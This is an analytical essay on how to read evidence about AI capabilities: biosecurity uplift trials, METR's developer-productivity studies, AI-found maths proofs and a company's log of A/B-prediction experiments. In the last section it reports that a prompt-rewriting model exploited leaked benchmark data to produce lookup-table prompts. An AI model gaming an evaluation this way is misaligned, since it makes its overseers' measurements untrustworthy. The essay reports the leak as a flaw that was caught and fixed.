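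For Active Site's trial, the upper end was 6.9 percentage points. That is below a margin of 10 points but above one of 5, and nobody had registered either margin. What counts as harmful depends partly on the world outside the laboratory. When forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues imagined a trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The 2025 result is strong evidence against that scenario for novices with mid-2025 models and eight weeks to work. It has little bearing on experts, newer models, or people with specialised tools.

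The trial's most durable finding may be the baseline. Five successes in 76 give an interval from about 3% to 14%, which excludes both the planners' 18.8% and the virologists' 30%. One of the trial's authors makes a similar point in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noting that experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. The author also warns that such trials may understate what models can do in the real world, where users have longer to learn and other developers build helpful tools, and concludes that trials cannot be the only basis for judging risk.

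Any single null result is of limited use because trials are slow compared with model releases. Developers released four leading models while the trial was running, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The METR post proposes repeating the trial about every six months, with quicker written tests for each model in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, roughly as much as a major biology benchmark, and took four people more than a year. The post also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since safeguards take months to develop.

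How much a decision can rely on a weak null result depends on whether the decision can be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if the next trial finds that the model helps novices, so a null result with 36% power may be enough to justify keeping the model available for another six months, provided the risk in the meantime is low. A company that publishes the model's weights cannot take them back, so the same evidence is much too weak to justify publishing them.

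## AI tools and experienced developers: a slowdown and a repeat that broke down

The laboratory trial tested AI with people who had never done the work before. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, has instead run trials with programmers working on software they have known for years. In the first trial, AI tools made the programmers slower. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, so many programmers avoided working without AI that METR could not trust the result.

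### The first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers averaged five years' experience on their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

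Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval, 2% to 39%). The interval excludes zero, so this is a measured slowdown, not a null result.

The developers had forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. METR considered presenting this misjudgment as the main result, because the evidence for it was stronger than the evidence for a slowdown. One end of the interval for the slowdown is close to zero, but the whole interval is far from a 20% saving. METR led with the slowdown because it was confident in the measurement and thought that "developers overestimate AI" would understate what it had found.

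### What the team fixed in advance

The paper describes no registered plan, but developers defined their tasks and made their forecasts before the random assignment, so AI could not change what counted as a task. The outcome was the time a developer spent on each task, including any corrections after another developer reviewed it. Some earlier studies instead counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase by writing wordier code.

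The analysis was less settled. Partway through the trial, the team told the expert forecasters that it would compare the average time with AI and the average time without. By that measure, tasks took 34% longer with AI. The published 19% comes from a regression:

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

change in time = exp(β) − 1

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the other tasks, and the regression corrects for this. The adjustment is sensible, and it reduced the estimated slowdown, so the team is unlikely to have chosen it to get a more striking number. But such adjustments also reduce noise, which can help a result reach significance.

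The choice of interval matters more, because the lower end of the published interval is a slowdown of only 2%. That interval treats the tasks as separate observations. Clustering by developer gave similar results, but resampling developers and then tasks within each developer gave a somewhat wider interval. On the logarithmic scale used in the regression, an interval only about an eighth wider would have included zero. The slowdown is therefore fairly secure as a finding about these 16 people, but less secure as one about experienced developers in general, because 16 is a small sample.

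Other checks supported the result. The team changed its method of random assignment after the first 25 tasks, and without those tasks the slowdown was 20%. The slowdown was almost the same whether measured from screen recordings or from the times developers reported.

The team also examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their own code and the unreliability of the AI (developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions). It warned that the trial was too small to rely on any one of these analyses, and one result did change after publication. The only developer recorded as having more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor had worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a gain. A second developer then told the team that they had misreported their experience and had used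 Cursor for over 100 hours. Adding that developer to the group reduced its speedup to about zero.

### The repeat

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. By then many developers were using agents, programs such as Claude Code that carry out a whole series of coding steps by themselves. The repeat had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the two groups separately:

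| Trial and group | Tools | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, 10 returning developers | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the repeat include zero, so neither group shows a clear speedup. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, warns that people were sharing the result as an 18% productivity boost. That number comes from ten developers, and METR did not endorse it.

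The difference between the two trials is clearer than either result from the repeat. In the repeat, the returning developers took 0.82 times as long with AI as without it, compared with 1.19 times in the first trial. Dividing 0.82 by 1.19 gives 0.69, with an interval from roughly 0.50 to 0.95 if the two estimates are independent. AI was therefore probably more useful to these developers than in the first trial, but the repeat alone can't show whether it saved them time. The comparison is rough because six of the original 16 developers did not return and the tasks were different.

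In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues explained that they did not trust the new data, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. After the first trial, one participant had already said they would probably not join another such study for the same reason.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Others submitted tasks but didn't complete some of those randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer completed none of them.

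METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals, but the pay and the tools changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Finally, developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

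### How missing tasks can hide a gain

Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would shorten three of them by 80% and make no difference to the other seven. The developer can't face doing the three by hand, so never submits them. Then

true saving: 0.7 × 0% + 0.3 × 80% = 24%

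measured saving: 0%

With AI, the ten tasks would take 7.6 hours instead of 10, but the trial includes only the seven tasks on which AI makes no difference. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would not fix this error, and better AI could increase it. If a new model shortened five of the ten tasks by 80% and the developer held back all five, the true saving would rise to 40% while the measured saving stayed at zero.

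For the bias to work in this direction, developers must have some idea of which tasks AI will help with. The first trial suggests they do, although they were badly wrong about the average effect. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as their forecasts became less optimistic. METR therefore thinks the repeat probably gives a lower bound on the true benefit.

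In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the public data to estimate how large the hidden benefit might be. AI shortened tasks by 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those that had gained most. Under those assumptions, the estimated overall saving rose to about 20%.

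The difference between 12% and 5% fits METR's account, but it is weak evidence. TFD gives no intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. The 20% is, as TFD makes clear, an illustration that depends on the assumption about what is missing. METR reported the share of developers who held back at least one task. Those tasks could be a small part of their work, so the true share of missing tasks might be well below half. But the missing tasks, like the three in the example, could also have gained far more than any in the sample. The data can't settle this because they contain nothing about tasks that developers never submitted.

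### Six alternatives and their weaknesses

METR listed six other ways to measure the effect of AI on developers. Each avoids part of the problem.

| Design | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people accept working without AI | Expensive, and a short burst of work may not be typical |
| Records of ordinary work | Large samples, and nobody has to give up AI | People and firms choose when to use AI |
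| Questionnaires | Cheap and quick | People misjudge their own gains |
| Fixed tasks set by the researchers | Developers can't hold back the tasks that gain most | The tasks may be unlike developers' own work |
| Tests of AI working alone | No need to recruit developers | They don't measure how much a person gains |
| Assigning AI to whole developers instead of tasks | Less choice over which tasks to submit | More people refuse to join, and power is lower |

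The last design loses statistical power because each developer works in only one condition, so 57 developers with 800 tasks would count for little more than 57 observations. It would also require half the participants to give up AI completely, when many of them would not give it up for even half their tasks.

METR tried one kind of work record, using 5,305 transcripts of sessions between seven of its own technical staff and Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR compared that with the time each person had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as loose upper limits, because people use AI where they expect it to do well and sometimes on work they would otherwise have skipped. METR also checked the model's estimates against only 34 human ones, and most of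 the model's were too long.

The person with the largest saving usually ran more than two agents at once. The trials had developers do one task at a time, so the results may leave out gains from running agents in parallel, even on the tasks developers submitted.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times to examine whether faster coding leads to more finished software. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With agents, the delay was in code review, because reviewers took longer and asked for more changes. Firms did not adopt the tools at random times, so early adopters may have differed from later ones in other ways. Still, the study shows why a productivity gain on one task can overstate the benefit to a firm.

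Tests of AI working alone have a different problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, used the fixed-task design. Participants had eight working hours to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers gave for refusing. But the pilot compares only two models on one task, so it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

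### What workers report

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. Half of them reported working at least three times as fast because of AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

AI can speed up work by much more than it raises the work's value, because it changes what people choose to do. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the speedup is 3.9 times. If the website hardly matters, the value of the week's work has barely changed.

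The sample was not representative. METR recruited partly through its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more. In the two cases where it could see the work, it was confident that the person had overstated the change in value.

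In the first trial, developers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the people in the survey made the same error, a reported speedup of 3 times would be about 2. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor with different people and tools, but even with a larger error, the gain could still be real. The survey is some evidence that AI was helping technical workers by 2026, but it doesn't reliably show how much. METR (2026) raised similar objections to a survey of Anthropic's staff, including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

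### Faster research at Anthropic

A November 2026 finding may look like a direct reversal of the slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by a combined index of benchmark scores. METR's overall estimate was about double the earlier pace, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

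This measures how quickly one company's models improve, whereas the trials measured how long a developer takes to finish a task. The staff were using powerful models that Anthropic had not released, on work very different from maintaining an old open-source project, and no control group worked without AI. METR had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI, and readers can't fully check that judgment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The index may also exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

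In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure, putting their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Suppose half the time needed to produce a better model goes on staff work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If staff work became 12 times as fast and the waiting didn't change, the total time would fall to 0.5 / 12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of what it was, making the company only about 1.8 times as fast. A large individual gain is therefore compatible with a doubling of the company's pace, but neither proves the other.

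### Wrong, or out of date?

None of this later evidence shows that the first trial was wrong. Researchers could show that only by finding a serious error in its data, or by giving similar developers the early-2025 tools again and finding no slowdown. The repeat tested newer tools, so it addressed a different claim, just as GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test was not evidence about GPT-4. Becker and colleagues put "Early-2025" in the title of their paper and wrote that future models might well speed up developers in exactly the same setting.

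The slowdown is therefore still a valid result for the developers and tools studied, but it is out of date for current ones. It never supported the general claim that AI slows down experienced programmers, so citing it for that claim in late 2026 is a misuse. No reliable number has replaced it. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

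The finding that developers misjudge their own gains may last longer, because it depends on people's judgment as well as on the tools. But it too needs a new test, because agents have changed how developers work and how easily they can track their time. METR knows of no other study comparing reported and measured gains in the same group.

The change between the two trials may also have causes other than better models. The returning developers had more practice with AI by the time of the repeat, and the new developers included people working on smaller and younger projects. A study can isolate the effect of the model by randomly assigning old and new models during the same period, as the November 2026 pilot did. This is possible only while the old model is still available, and companies often withdraw models within a year or two. If the original trial included a model with downloadable weights,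 another team could run the same model years later.

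## Open mathematics problems: when one checked success is enough

METR's trials measured an average, so the result depended on which developers and tasks were included. Some negative claims are much easier to overturn. The claim that no AI system can solve an open mathematical problem (one nobody has solved yet) is refuted by a single correct solution, however many times the system failed first.

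It is a different claim that AI systems don't solve such problems reliably, or don't solve them more cheaply than mathematicians do. Let p be the share of problems in some collection that a system would solve. The two claims are then

cannot: p = 0

does not reliably: p < r, where r is the rate that would count as reliable

One success shows that the success rate p is above zero, but it is almost no evidence about whether p is above a threshold r. To establish that, researchers have to count every attempt and calculate an interval for p. If the claim is a comparison, r is the success rate of a tuned baseline.

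Proofs avoid the false wins that repeated tries produce in noisy tests, but only if the checking is very strict. If referees accepted 1% of wrong proofs and a company sent them 4,000 wrong ones, they would accept 40. This is one reason to write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of Lean's core checker in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

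### 700 problems and several success rates

The 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran an AI agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025.

Aletheia checked its own answers in ordinary language and passed 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded these. They found 12 too ambiguous to mark and reached a clear verdict on the other 200:

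- 137 were wrong.
- 50 were correct but missed the intended question, often by reading it in a way that made it trivial.
- 8 answered the intended question, but the literature already contained a solution. Aletheia had cited that solution in five cases and worked out its own in three.
- 5 answered the intended question and appeared to be new. Two of these solved the whole problem and three solved part of it.

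| What counts as success | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 212 candidates | Share of 200 graded answers | Share of 63 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct as worded | 63 | 9.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 100% |
| Answers the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 20.6% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| New and complete | 2 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 3.2% |

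The same week of computing could therefore produce a headline figure of 31.5% or 0.3%. The right denominator depends on the reader's purpose. A mathematician deciding whether to read an answer that Aletheia has approved needs the share of graded answers, and should expect about two in three to be wrong. Someone planning to run Aletheia on another list of problems needs the share of all 700. The percentages of all 700 are minimums, because the mathematicians did not grade the 488 answers that Aletheia rejected. The last column shows that about four in five of the correct answers missed the point of the question.

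The number of new solutions was also hard to establish. At one point the team counted nine, but literature searches and advice from outside experts reduced the count to five. This work took longer than checking the proofs, and Feng and colleagues treat even the final count as an upper bound. Their experts thought that none of the five deserved its own research paper and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The team concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

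The study refuted the claim that AI cannot solve any open problem, but it did not address whether AI can solve problems that experts have worked hard on and failed to solve.

### Problems that experts had failed to solve

That stronger claim was refuted in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes this result and AI solutions to two other well-studied Erdős problems as a watershed, although Bloom had previously criticised people for using the website's problems to measure AI progress.

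*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two hypotheses about how fast computers can solve basic problems, using an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. Textbook methods take time proportional to n² for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and under the hypotheses no algorithm could lower either exponent. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

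The hypotheses were themselves claims of "cannot", which computer scientists believed after decades of failed attempts, and one algorithm was enough to refute them. The size of the improvement didn't matter. For a million numbers, the saving from the new 3SUM exponent is

n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008 ≈ 1.011

or about 1% of the steps, and constant factors that this calculation ignores could easily cancel it. Whether the new algorithm is faster in practice is a separate, comparative claim, which would require timing it against well-tuned existing programs.

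Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried a similar approach and failed. They used other algebraic identities, while Claude's algorithm used one that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Their failure was much weaker evidence against the approach than against the identities they had tried.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the volunteers and organisations who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct a day later. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and superforecasters had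 given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of them by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### What the companies disclosed

One checked success is enough to show that AI can solve an open mathematics problem. To estimate how often it does so and what it costs, a reader also needs to know how many problems were tried, how much humans helped and how much the computing cost. The companies have disclosed only some of this.

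The 3SUM algorithm came from a session in which an Anthropic employee used an internal model to investigate open problems in cryptography. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that the session produced 16 million tokens of output without human input. They do not say how many problems the employee tried or what the session cost. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of joint work by Alpöge and Claude on the Riemann proof but gives no computing cost.

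OpenAI disclosed more about its October 6 release, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems, had used many agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing.

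If each group counts as one solved problem, the October success rate was 372 / 4,000, or 9.3%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the solutions came with Lean code, which gives a computer-checked rate of 3.2%. The 9.3% probably overstates the rate of complete solutions, because OpenAI described some results as significant progress. The company has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell whether it succeeded mainly on the easier ones. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes three withdrawals since the release, all from a cluster of manuscripts without Lean proofs.

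Reported costs also depend on which attempts are counted. When OpenAI released ten results in August, it said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 per result. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, recounts that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success. The $2,000 apparently excludes those failed attempts.

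The same post mentions that two already publicly available models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, have since proved one of the ten results in an ordinary chat window. The lack of earlier successes did not mean that these models were incapable of the proof. It was partly because few people had asked them for it. The later users did, however, have the advantage of knowing that the problem was within reach.

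### A fixed list and a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The Erdős Problems AI wiki, which tracks AI work on Bloom's list, has the same limitation. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the wiki as an observational record of varied activity, unlike a project with a bounded set of problems.

To measure a success rate, Bloom chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty before any model attempted them for the benchmark. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, a rate of 2.9% (95% interval from about 1% to 10%), and the other four solved none.

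This shows that Astra can solve such problems, but it is weak evidence that Astra is better at them than any one of the others. If exactly one of two equally good models solves each of two problems, the same model will solve both half the time by chance.

Astra's two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, more than 40 times as much, because a user also has to pay for the failed attempts. Astra solved a third problem for $405, but they left it out of the score because it exceeded the intended budget. Astra had run with about twice that budget because OpenAI had not yet published its prices.

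They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. The table includes the original run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Astra's reliability evidently depends on the problem. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, so its successes on them in the original run were not luck. It can solve problems 548 and 571, but not reliably. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

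These rates were measured on a list of hard problems with a limited budget. Requiring Lean makes the task harder, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. The rates are compatible with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which used a different model, much more time and a human partner.

### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the solution is new. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that nobody had marked as solved. Aletheia's answer to Erdős problem 397 was correct, and other AI systems later found the same one. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the problem had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

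Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs of direct copying and found none in the three cases they class as rediscoveries. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed a solution during training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". A reproduced proof shows that AI can write such a proof, but not that it can discover one. The First Proof project guards against this problem by using questions that mathematicians have answered without publishing the solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the project's second round, four AI systems between them earned at least one passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems.

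The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof to copy. Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival proof, written without AI, was still an unfinished draft that he had shared privately. A new proof can still rely heavily on familiar ideas. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, but thought that nobody had managed to combine them before.

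Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as stated on the website, which had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then discovered that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. In another project, an agent worked through 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, which belonged to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously solved. For one of the others, the answer depended on which definition of "density" Erdős had meant.

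A dishonest or careless submission could also redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. The people who certified the Riemann proof therefore did more than run the code. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which lists four conditions:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
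2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

The vetted statement came from Lean's shared mathematical library, not Alpöge's own code. Like registering an outcome before a trial, keeping the statement separate from the proof stops the solver from substituting an easier target.

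The division of work between people and AI is harder to verify, because outsiders have to rely on what the people involved disclose. In the 3SUM session, the employee had asked Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it produced the new algorithm instead. If that account is complete, the result refutes the claim that AI cannot make a major discovery without human guidance. The original algorithm had already refuted the hypotheses before Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it and derived further consequences.

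The Riemann proof refutes the claim that AI cannot make a decisive contribution to a problem of that difficulty, but it does not show that Claude would have found the proof alone. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge steered the work towards certain approaches, while Claude contributed technical steps, including the length of a key chain of operations. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Testing whether AI could do such work alone would require giving a model only the statement of an open problem, with no human guidance after that, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with their 68 problems.

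## Reporting failed attempts: a research programme that logged every verdict

OpenAI published 372 groups of mathematical results but no data on the problems its model failed to solve. Squoosh, a company that uses AI to test web pages, has published a log of both its successes and failures. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes six weeks of experiments on whether a language model can predict the result of an A/B test from screenshots. In an A/B test, a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and counts which produces more sales or sign-ups. An appendix lists the experiments in order, with a date and a verdict for each.

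### From the first failure to the final claim

The tests came from the case library of an agency that redesigns web pages for clients. In the 337 tests with a recorded winner, the new version had beaten the old one 257 times, or 76%. A program that always picks the new version would therefore look 76% accurate without knowing anything about web pages. To correct for this, Dooskin scored the model with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

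κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These are the main entries in the log:

| Date (2026) | Experiment | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | First prompt, 67 tests | Accuracy came from favouring new versions | Failed |
| May 27 | Revised prompt | Missed its registered targets | Failed |
| May 27 | Rewritten prompt | Met its targets, but κ was about 0 on the whole collection | Mixed |
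| May 27 | Automatic prompt search | Data leak | Failed |
| May 28 | Search repeated without the leak | 16.7-point gain on held-out tests | Met 3 of 4 criteria |
| May 29 | Next stage of the search | Failed on held-out tests | Failed |
| May 30–31 | Nine other ideas | No effect | Null |
| June 8 | Larger benchmark, 330 tests | κ = 0.141 (0.034 to 0.248) | Weak skill |
| June 9 | Audit of the recorded winners | κ = 0.311 for confident predictions | Exploratory |
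| June 9 | Held-out test of unanimous predictions | κ = −0.100 (−0.200 to 0.000) | Inconclusive |

In the automatic search, one language model read another's mistakes and rewrote its prompt. Information about the benchmark leaked to the rewriting model, which then produced prompts that worked as lookup tables for the benchmark's items. The team found the leak in an audit, fixed it and obtained the 16.7-point gain the next day. A day later, the next stage of the search only tied with the baseline on a balanced set of tests and did worse on data from elsewhere, though it used a further-developed prompt and so was not an exact repeat. The log gives no sample size or interval for the 16.7-point gain, so a reader can't tell how easily chance could have produced it.

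The June 8 benchmark was the first to show any skill across all tests, but the audit a day later weakened that result. Of 336 recorded winners, 148 (44%) came from A/B tests with no statistically significant difference between the versions, so the agency's "winner" may have been due to chance. On the significant results alone, κ was 0.108, with an interval from −0.049 to 0.264.

The team then looked at how strongly the model preferred each winner, using the 16 to 20 votes it had collected per test while swapping the order of the screenshots. When it kept only tests with a clear majority, such as 16 votes to 4, 49% of tests remained and κ rose to 0.311 on the significant results, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.555. The team examined four thresholds, and only this one gave an interval that excluded zero on those results. A Bonferroni correction for four thresholds would widen the interval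 to roughly −0.03 to 0.65.

For the held-out test, the team registered a stricter rule, under which only unanimous votes counted. The model made 33 unanimous predictions on 109 tests. It picked the new version 27 times and the old one 6 times, while the new version had really won 31 times. All six picks of the old version were wrong, so 25 of the 33 predictions were right:

observed agreement: 25/33 = 0.758

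chance agreement: (27/33 × 31/33) + (6/33 × 2/33) = 0.780

κ = (0.758 − 0.780) / (1 − 0.780) = −0.100

The model was 76% accurate on the predictions it was surest of, and always picking the new version would have been 94% accurate.

The interval, from −0.200 to 0.000, does not rule out the earlier κ of about 0.3. Dooskin calculated it by resampling the 109 tests, and because the model had never correctly picked an old version in any of them, no resample could give a κ above zero. The power calculation is a better guide, and it gives the test a 36% to 59% chance of detecting a true κ of 0.30. The plan required at least about 140 unanimous predictions for any confirmation and classed a disappointing result on fewer as inconclusive.

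Squoosh offers a tool that predicts a winner when the votes are lopsided and otherwise abstains. It labels the tool's accuracy as exploratory and leaves the feature off by default until a new test succeeds. It registered that test on June 10 and will run it on about 300 past A/B tests from a partner. If the model is again unanimous on 30% of them, it will make only about 90 predictions, still short of 140.

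Some of the verdicts are too strong. Dooskin's definition of "refuted" includes any result whose interval contains zero on trustworthy data, which is usually inconclusive under the three-verdict rule. Another claim, that a more expensive model is equivalent to the cheaper one, is logged as confirmed because the difference in κ, −0.037 (−0.152 to 0.076), lay inside a registered band of ±0.20. The cheaper model's κ on those tests was 0.214, so a model with almost no skill could have fallen within the band. The interval supports the narrower claim that the expensive model is unlikely to be better by more than about 0.08.

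Squoosh is also studying its own product, keeps its plans in its own code repository and cannot publish the agency's data, so outsiders have to take much of the log on trust.

### What the successes alone would have shown

If Squoosh had published only its favourable results, readers would have learned that a rewritten prompt met its registered targets, that a later one gained 16.7 points on held-out tests, and that the model beat chance on 330 tests. They would also have learned that its confident predictions were about twice as good as the rest of the evidence suggested, and that two separate runs gave the same answer on all 31 unanimous predictions they shared. These statements are all true, and together they would suggest that the model can predict A/B tests, that it improves with tuning, and that its confidence is a reliable guide to when it is right.

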